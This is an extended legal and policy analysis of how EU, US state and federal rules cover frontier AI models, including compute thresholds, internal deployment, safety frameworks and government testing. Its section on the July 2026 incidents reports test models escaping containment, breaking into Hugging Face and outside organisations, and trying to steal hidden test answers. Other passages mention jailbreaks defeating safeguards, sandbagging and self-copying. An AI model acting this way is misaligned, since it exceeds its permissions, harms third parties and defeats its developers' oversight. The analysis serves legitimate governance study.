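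Training after the main run makes this worse. DeepSeek spent about $294,000 turning V3 into the reasoning model R1, compared with nearly $6 million on V3 itself. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, V3 scored 39% and R1 almost 80%. If another company had done this extra training, the work would have fallen far below the one-third mark, despite the large improvement in reasoning.

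California's decision to count later training helps only when that training takes a lot of computing. Counting it would not have brought R1 anywhere near 10^26. Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more time on each question, which doesn't add to its training compute.

The EU can deal with such cases by designating a model below its threshold, but California's regulators have no similar power under SB 53. This is an advantage of the European law if the Commission notices a dangerous model in time. However, the EU can designate only general-purpose models. Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences from the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That was above the threshold for biological models in Biden's order, but Evo 2 is too specialised to be covered by either the EU's rules on general-purpose models or SB 53. Its developers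 left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data, though neither law required them to.

Compute is a good first filter because it is easy to measure and can be estimated before training, but it is a poor test on its own, particularly if nobody updates the threshold.

### The classified benchmark

According to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, the June 2026 order instead gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

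Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building is likely to qualify. They can choose whether to give the government early access, and the order rules out using this framework to require a licence to release models.

The DeepSeek example makes a capability test attractive, because the NSA can designate a model that is good at hacking even if it took little compute to train, and can leave out a large model that is bad at it. There are also decent reasons to keep the test secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if it wanted to avoid designation. The test may also draw on what the NSA knows about breaking into computers, and publishing that would help attackers.

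Critics mainly object that developers cannot appeal. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that the government can decide whether to tell developers about its assessments. It quotes Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Koopman is right, but the label itself creates no duty, so a developer that thinks the NSA made a mistake can ignore the programme. His objection would be much stronger if a later law attached compulsory duties to the same label, because a company should be able to see and challenge the evidence for imposing them.

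The public has a different reason to object, because nobody outside the government can tell whether the test is too lenient or whether an official has left out a favoured company's model. The EU publishes its criteria and must publish its list of models, so outsiders can at least criticise both.

The order also applies only to models that are good at hacking. A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon, but was mediocre at finding software flaws, would not qualify. The NSA also can't apply its test before training begins, because there is no model to test yet, whereas a developer can apply the compute formula at that stage.

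A better system would probably use compute to decide which developers have to report and test, and the test results to decide which models need the strictest precautions. The government could keep the most sensitive test questions secret while publishing the kinds of ability it measures and letting developers appeal. The EU's system already comes fairly close to this, since the legal test is capability and compute only creates a presumption that a model meets it.

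### When the duties begin

Companies often have a model for months before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release in March 2023 (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Before release, employees may use a model to write software, check security or help build its successor. Some models are never released. If one of them escaped or sabotaged the company's research, the consequences could be as serious as with a model on sale.

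#### The AI Act

The AI Act is confusing about the stage at which it starts to cover a model. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. "Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time, for example as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. Under Article 2(8), the Act also does not apply to research, testing or development before that point.

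Other passages imply that duties start earlier. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, and it can easily know this before training ends. The duty to assess systemic risks covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Signatories of the Code of Practice commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continuing development only if they judge the risks acceptable.

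The two sets of passages are reasonably consistent for a model that the developer releases in the EU. Once the model is on the market, the AI Office can ask what the developer did during training. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from its first large pre-training run, the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and includes everything the provider later does to that model.

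The passages are hard to reconcile when a developer never releases its model. Suppose a company discovers in testing that its new model is too dangerous to sell and keeps it for its own engineers. On a literal reading, the company never placed the model on the market, so the duties never applied, even though the model could be more dangerous than any model they cover.

Pistillo looks for a way around this result. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use in the Union", where a system means a model together with the software and permissions it needs to do useful work. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model also counts as placed on the market. An internal coding agent at a company's Paris office is such a system, so the model inside it would be covered even if no customer ever used it.

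He also argues that the alternative would be perverse, because the Act would apply to a company's weaker internal tools but not to its most powerful ones. The exemption for scientific research would not help the company much either, since it covers models built and used solely for scientific research, not agents that help develop commercial products.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, a recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it, and the article on the Act's scope refers to putting systems into service, not models. Second, under the same recital, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The Commission repeats this in its FAQ. A model that checks customers' messages for abuse would therefore be covered, while one that only helps researchers plan experiments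 might not be. A company could dispute many cases in between.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memorandum, calls the matter an open question. Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act would mostly not cover research and testing done before a company starts using a model internally.

#### California and Illinois

SB 53 is much clearer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, and the definition of a frontier model doesn't mention the market. Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must send summaries of these assessments to the state, normally every three months.

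The law still ties some duties to release. A developer has to publish its report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others, and giving outside testers access doesn't count as release. The public may therefore know nothing about an internal model even while a state office receives summaries about it.

Illinois goes slightly further in the wording of its law. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says that SB 315 expressly names development as an activity that can bring a company under the law. But it adds that the main disclosure duties in Illinois, as in California, begin when a developer releases a new or substantially changed model. Both states control training indirectly, California through assessments of internal use and Illinois through annual audits.

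### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their closed environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that two models, including OpenAI's flagship, were trying to steal the hidden answers to their test. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

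The AI Act is hard to apply to the incidents because the harm happened outside the companies while the models were still in testing. The AI Office has sent both companies questions, but lawyers disagree about whether it has any authority over the incidents.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He said that nobody drafting the Act foresaw escapes like these, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

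An unnamed Commission official took the opposite view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates around the world, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants this power, but gives it little legal support. The EU has separate safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, so it doesn't need to treat a leak as the sale of a medicine. The AI Act has no such rules for AI laboratories. Its duties depend on a company supplying a model or system, and a company doesn't do that by suffering a break-in, even one that affects the market.

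The Commission has better arguments than this one. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The AI Office would then ask whether the company had taken the precautions the Act requires of providers, and the escape would be the evidence that it hadn't. Both companies already sell models with systemic risk in the EU and have signed the Code of Practice, which covers development, but the code can't create a duty for a model the Act doesn't cover.

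Whether the exclusion for unreleased models applies may depend largely on how the tested models were related to those on sale. Developers usually train an existing model further instead of starting from nothing, and under the Commission's guidelines the result can still be the same model. If OpenAI or Anthropic was testing a new version of a model that Europeans could already use, the exclusion would be hard to invoke. Huxiu describes the OpenAI model as an internal research model that the company never meant to release, which would favour Scannell's reading. That description fits poorly with The Next Web's report that the flagship was involved.

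The Commission could also try to argue that OpenAI's test falls outside the exclusion in Article 2(8), which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside one.

Under the current text, Scannell seems right about a completely new model that a company has never sold or put into use. The Commission has a good case if the model is a version of one already on the market. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and only if a company challenges a decision.

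California's SB 53 would apply to the same incidents more easily, at least for models above its threshold, because nobody would have to show that OpenAI had placed a model on the market. SB 53 does not define "internal use", so whether running a test qualifies could be disputed, but a test in which a model gets past its developer's controls is close to what the legislature had in mind. The break-ins were far below the law's level for a catastrophe, but a developer would still have to take them into account because it must assess the risk of something worse.

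The EU could remove the doubt by amending the Act so that its safety duties start with the first large pre-training run, which the guidelines already treat as the beginning of a model's lifecycle. This would bring some research under regulation, but most universities and start-ups would not be affected if the change applied only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

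## Risk assessments and safety frameworks

The EU and California place much the same basic requirements on the developers their laws cover. CSIS found four duties in all nine frameworks it compared: developers must write a safety framework, assess what their models could do, reduce the risks, and publish the framework, sometimes only in part. The laws differ in how much detail they require and who can read it. No enacted law sets the level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model, though some leave developers more freedom to decide than others.

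### Article 55 of the AI Act

The AI Act deals with the most capable models in a few lines. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, which includes attacking it to find its weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it;
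- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

The article doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, and it gives no number of deaths or probability of disaster. It also doesn't expressly forbid companies from releasing a dangerous model. A provider could read "assess and mitigate" as requiring it to make a risk very small or only to reduce it.

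Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, providers may use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Unlike following the code, following such a standard will create a legal presumption that the provider complies.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

CSET called the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter first calls for each signatory to write a safety framework that describes how the company assesses and reduces risks, how much risk it accepts and who is responsible. It suggests that a senior executive who does not also run research or products monitor risk.

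In the framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far, and explain its reasoning. For example, if its current model can help a trained biologist but not a beginner make a weapon, the company must estimate when a later model will be able to help a beginner. The company must give the AI Office the full framework within five business days of its approval, and review it at least once a year after releasing a model.

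The company does a full risk assessment of each model before release. During training, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computation.

#### Identifying and analysing risks

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack worse.
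- **Loss of control:** people lose control of the model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists having its goals changed.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example on a power grid.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of whole populations or important decision-makers.

CSIS found that none of the American state bills covers manipulation. It is probably the hardest of the four risks to test, since a laboratory can't easily reproduce months of personalised messages to millions of voters.

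The company must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include major accidents and the concentration of power. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. The code applies the precautionary principle here, so a lack of good data is not a reason to leave a risk out.

Next, the company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It gathers outside evidence, such as incident records and expert interviews, and tests the model. The estimate can be as loose as "moderate" or as exact as a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros.

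The rules on testing are stricter. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's dangerous abilities as the attackers in the scenario. If a criminal could remove the safeguards, testing a public version that refuses to answer isn't enough, so testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards where they need it. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately performs badly on tests. Under the code, 20 working days is enough for most tests, and it normally calls for outside evaluators as well.

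#### Setting the acceptable level

The company divides each of the four named risks into tiers, mainly according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be more dangerous than the one the model has reached. In its framework, the company explains which safeguards each tier requires and when it would consider the risk acceptable.

The company must leave a safety margin, because testers may have missed an ability or someone may bypass a safeguard. It must also justify its choice of tiers, both for each risk and for all the risks together.

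The code requires each company to decide what level of risk is unacceptable and to justify that decision. Neither the code nor the Act sets a level itself. A company could comply formally by setting an absurdly high limit, but the AI Office could then object that the justification is inadequate.

#### Safeguards and security

The company chooses its own safeguards. It might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor conversations, or initially release the model only to vetted users. The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

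The security rules aim to stop theft of the model weights. At a minimum, companies must plan for a group roughly equal to ten experienced hackers with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. They must also plan for insiders, which under the code include a model that tries to copy itself out. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more than €1 million, but companies have to prepare for one only if they expect it to attack them. Developers of the best models would find it hard to argue that they don't expect such an attack.

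A model is exempt from this protection if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is reasonable because a thief would gain little, but the exemption will cover more models as open-weight models improve.

#### Going ahead and reporting

Each signatory decides for itself whether a model's risks are acceptable. If it doesn't judge them acceptable, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess the model again before it continues developing, selling or using it. It may also have to withdraw a model already on sale. This requirement is the closest rule in force to SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, but it is broader because it also covers training.

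By the time of release, the company must send the AI Office a report on the model. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report also contains the test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's answers from each relevant test, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

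The AI Office sees the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, but it doesn't approve models beforehand. A company that the Office thinks is acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it promptly sends the justification for release. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

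A company can skip the outside evaluators and the public summary if its model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the code's full assessment, as long as the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This saves a lot of repeated work, but it treats the absence of known problems as evidence of safety.

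### Who signed the code, and what signing changes

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that the safety chapter hardly affects, because it covers only the most advanced models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

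xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, has to prove in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Explaining Meta's refusal to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Kaplan had a point about the wording. The Act doesn't require a company to find the risks acceptable before proceeding, or to forecast its future models. The code's defenders can answer that these are sensible ways to carry out a very general duty to reduce risk, and that a company that knowingly released a model with unacceptable risks would struggle to show that it had met that duty.

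The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both judged the code an adequate way to show compliance, but signing it neither changes a company's duties nor gives it immunity. Samwald and colleagues write that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Meta, which did not sign the code, has to show the Commission that it complies through "alternative adequate means", a phrase the Act doesn't define. It will probably spend more time answering questions than a signatory, but it has more freedom to argue about what Article 55 requires.

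### California's SB 53

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten matters:

1. using recognised standards and the industry's best practices;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
3. applying safeguards when a model might pose a catastrophic risk;
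4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company;
5. using outside assessors;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased weights;
8. responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure that staff follow the framework;
10. managing risks from internal use.

The developer has a lot of freedom in what it writes in its framework. For instance, it could say that it uses outside assessors only when it sees a need. But it breaks the law if it doesn't keep a promise it has published. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had already promised to publish frameworks like these, and SB 53 made them enforceable.

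As a side effect, a company that promises to stop at a precise threshold takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "carefully consider" its test results. Company lawyers will therefore tend to prefer vague wording, and SB 53 does little to prevent this. The code does more to prevent it because it requires measurable tiers.

Developers must review the framework every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. A company could therefore relax a threshold, release a model that the old threshold would have blocked, and publish and justify the change a few weeks later. Having to justify it in public is still a deterrent for a company that cares about its reputation.

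#### Catastrophic risk

A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The law excludes risks from information a model provides if people can already find it in a similar form somewhere other than a foundation model, such as in a textbook. Being able to get the same answer from another company's chatbot isn't enough. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't contribute materially to the harm.

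The single-incident requirement could produce strange results. If a hundred criminals each used a model to plan a poisoning that killed five people, 500 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold.

The threshold of 50 casualties helps define which harms developers must assess, but it does not limit what they may do. The law covers "foreseeable and material" risks without setting a probability at which a developer must stop. If two companies each found a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe, one could release its model while the other held back, and both could be obeying the law, provided they followed their own frameworks.

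#### The transparency report

The report that every frontier developer publishes with a new or substantially changed model includes basic information such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, explain how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else they did to follow their framework. They can put all this in the system card, the technical report that leading companies already tend to publish with a new model.

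Companies may remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger security from the reports. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

California relies mainly on the public to read these documents, while the EU relies on the AI Office. Researchers and journalists can compare the Californian reports and notice when a company's tests are weak, but they can't see what the company left out. The AI Office can see that information, but outsiders have to trust that it has enough experts to read a long technical file and is willing to challenge the company that wrote it.

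### What New York and Illinois add

The RAISE Act was originally stronger than California's SB 53. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature replaced most of it. The final law dropped the ban on release, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes it as largely California's law with several of New York's own provisions kept.

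The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 does and requires the framework to cover the same ten topics. But a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while under SB 53 it must describe only how it "approaches" them. This difference could matter in court because it gives New York a basis for rejecting a framework made of generalities.

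New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law, funded by large developers. These developers must file a statement before they can develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it at least every two years. The statement names the company's main owners and contacts, so it works more as a register than a safety check. California lets developers choose any reasonable schedule for reporting on the risks of internal use, while in New York the office must agree to any schedule other than every three months. The department can also write rules, which may let it ask for more detail later.

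Illinois SB 315 requires a framework on much the same topics, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Summaries of internal risks go to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the annual outside audit as the main new feature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also stops its cities and counties from making their own AI rules.

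An audit makes a detailed framework more valuable because an outsider can check whether the developer kept its measurable promises. Auditing a vague framework helps much less, since its promises are almost impossible to break. New York and Illinois also do not define what level of risk is unacceptable.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three states coordinated their laws and expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. If they do, the most detailed requirements will have the most effect. A company that has already written a policy with measurable tiers for the AI Office has little reason to write a separate, vaguer one for California, although it may publish less of the existing one there.

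### One dangerous finding under both systems

Suppose a large developer that has signed the code is about to release a new model in Europe and California. As a test, it asks biology graduates to plan the steps for making a dangerous virus. One group can use the model with its safeguards switched off, and the other has only a search engine. The group with the model does far better, and experts confirm that its plans would probably work.

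In Europe, the company must include this in its assessment, because biological weapons are one of the four named risks. It then compares the result with its tiers. If its framework allows the sale of a model this capable only when the safeguards stop nearly every attempt to get such help, the company may not release the model until it can show that they do. On a strict reading of the code, it also may not continue developing or using the model until then, except to fix the problem.

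The company trains the model to refuse, adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers and hires people to try to get past both. It must also improve its security if necessary, since anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. If the company were planning to publish the weights, refusal training would not be enough, because anyone could undo it cheaply. The company might then have to remove the dangerous material from the training data and train again, or keep the weights private.

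Once the company judges the risk acceptable, it can release the model. The AI Office receives the test results and the company's reasoning, and can challenge them. A company that hadn't signed the Code of Practice would still have to assess and reduce the risk under Article 55, but it could argue with the Commission about whether it ever had to stop.

In California, the company first has to decide whether this is a catastrophic risk. It very probably is, because a virus could easily harm more than 50 people, and the poor results of the group with the search engine suggest that the model gave more than public information.

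The next step depends on the framework. If the company promised in it not to release such a model without strong safeguards, releasing the model without them breaks the law. If the company promised only that senior managers would weigh the evidence, they can still approve the release after doing so. In either case, the company must publish a summary of the assessment and its result when it releases the model. It can leave out details that would help an attacker, but it can't claim that it found nothing worrying.

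California's government may not hear about the finding before the public does. A test result is not a "critical safety incident", since that term covers actual harm and certain kinds of deception by a model. The state would learn of it earlier only if the company had also assessed the risks of using the model internally and sent in its regular summary. The AI Office also has no right under the code to a report on the finding before release, so in both places a regulator may have to react to a model that people are already using.

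### Should the law set the limit?

US and EU aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work with this limit because they have decades of data on how parts fail. There is no comparable data on epidemics started with a chatbot's help, so a probability limit in the AI Act or SB 53 would have been a guess.

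Developers also know their own models best, and a fixed limit can go out of date, as compute thresholds do. These are good reasons not to put a percentage in a statute, but weaker reasons to leave the whole decision to a company that may lose billions of dollars if it delays a release and whose rivals may not wait. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies reserved the same right, the least careful of them could set the standard for all.

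A legislature could base its rules on a model's abilities instead of percentages. It might forbid the release of any model that gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon, unless independent testers have failed to get past its safeguards. People would still argue about what "substantial" means, but the company would no longer be the only one to decide. The code's tiers are already roughly like this, but regulators would need to write some of them themselves.

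### The September 2026 accord

The federal government has taken the opposite approach. On 29 September 2026, after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the EU's code, did not sign the accord.

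Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
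2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord allows that laws may follow but creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

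There is a reasonable case for the accord as a start. Its outside auditor and board committee go beyond what SB 53 requires, and its clause on hacking directly addresses the failures of that summer. Meta accepted the accord after refusing the EU's code. The accord may also gain some legal weight in California, because SB 53 requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they use the industry's agreed best practices. If the six companies agree on good standards, those standards could end up in documents that the state can enforce.

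Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is more sceptical and sums up the terms as "police yourselves". Basu notes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team is of little use if executives can ignore it. The board committee is meant to prevent this, but its members are directors of a company that wants to release its product.

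Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord and called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's description fits better, because the four layers deal with who checks the controls, and the reports go to the company's own board. Even if all four worked perfectly, they would confirm only that a company's controls operate as designed, and the company could have designed them to let through a model that helps people make biological weapons.

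## Government testing and independent audits

Developers do most of the testing of their own models. Outsiders examine some models too, but their access and powers differ widely.

| Examiner | Can the developer refuse? | Access | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Yes | Models before and after release, often with weakened safeguards | The developer decides what to change |
| Agencies under the June 2026 order | Yes | Models that are very good at hacking, for up to 30 days | The order requires nothing |
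| AI Office (EU) | No | The model, and its source code if necessary | The Commission can order changes or a withdrawal |
| External evaluators under the EU's code | Signatories must use them, with exceptions | The model, including versions with few safeguards | The company must take it into account in its risk assessment |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | No | Documents and other necessary materials | The company publishes the findings, and the state can sue |

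### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

One of its first tests was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Using publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), the testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The release was defensible for a model of that ability, but the agreement would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing a far more dangerous one.

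The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about its work use the name CAISI.

In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.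 The agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part.

The agreements don't require a company to fix the problems testers find. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI has no power to delay a release. No federal law requires a developer to sign an agreement.

#### An example of a test

CAISI also develops tests with private companies. In October 2026 its partner Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. CAISI's side chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale AI keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

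Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. More worryingly, the models usually answered even questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The test measures only part of the danger, because building a working weapon takes much more than answering written questions correctly. It does show a weakness in the models' judgment that developers could try to correct, though no federal rule requires them to.

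#### Money, leadership and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

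CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings. Administration officials told it to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Congress began asking about the pause in August. The pause matters because CAISI can't compel anyone to act, so publicity was the main way to put pressure on a company after a bad result.

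In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. An official told the news site The Information that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI after coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring CAISI more influence and money.

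A tester with the president's attention might be able to delay a dangerous model with a phone call, which CAISI could never do alone. But politics might also change a test result, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has while the reports stay secret.

### The June 2026 order, step by step

The June 2026 order created a second, partly overlapping route for government testing. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this procedure:

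1. **Designation.** At a developer's request, the NSA's director uses the classified benchmark to decide whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model".
2. **Government access.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The access comes with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.
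3. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose who else gets the model early. The aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, so a power company might use the model to find and repair its own software flaws before criminals can find them.

In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as the period before public release. The public may therefore have to wait longer. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government a single day would still be within the order's terms.

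Industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had the opposite concern. In Rosen and O'Brien's collection of comments from the institute, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Bearman pointed out that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. Bearman wanted testers to have the full 30 days. Bearman also wanted the government to state what a company should do about a bad result before passing the model on, which the order does not specify.

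Rosen and O'Brien also identify two gaps in coverage. The benchmarking process has no apparent role for independent evaluators, although the government may not be able to keep up with the number of new models. O'Brien worries about models that companies build only for internal use. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so the procedure is poorly suited to models with no planned release.

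#### No licence required

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or approval for developing or releasing a model. Just Security, a legal journal, pointed out that the president could hardly have created such a requirement anyway without support from a statute.

But Section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under Section 3, and the government has other statutes. The export controls of 12 June effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, and the government then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they returned (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Later that month, OpenAI said it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. It acted under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire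 to Licensing* (2026), and said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". The model became generally available on 9 July.

Critics with different politics concluded that the voluntary system was in practice a licensing system. They included the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right that generally favours technological development, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

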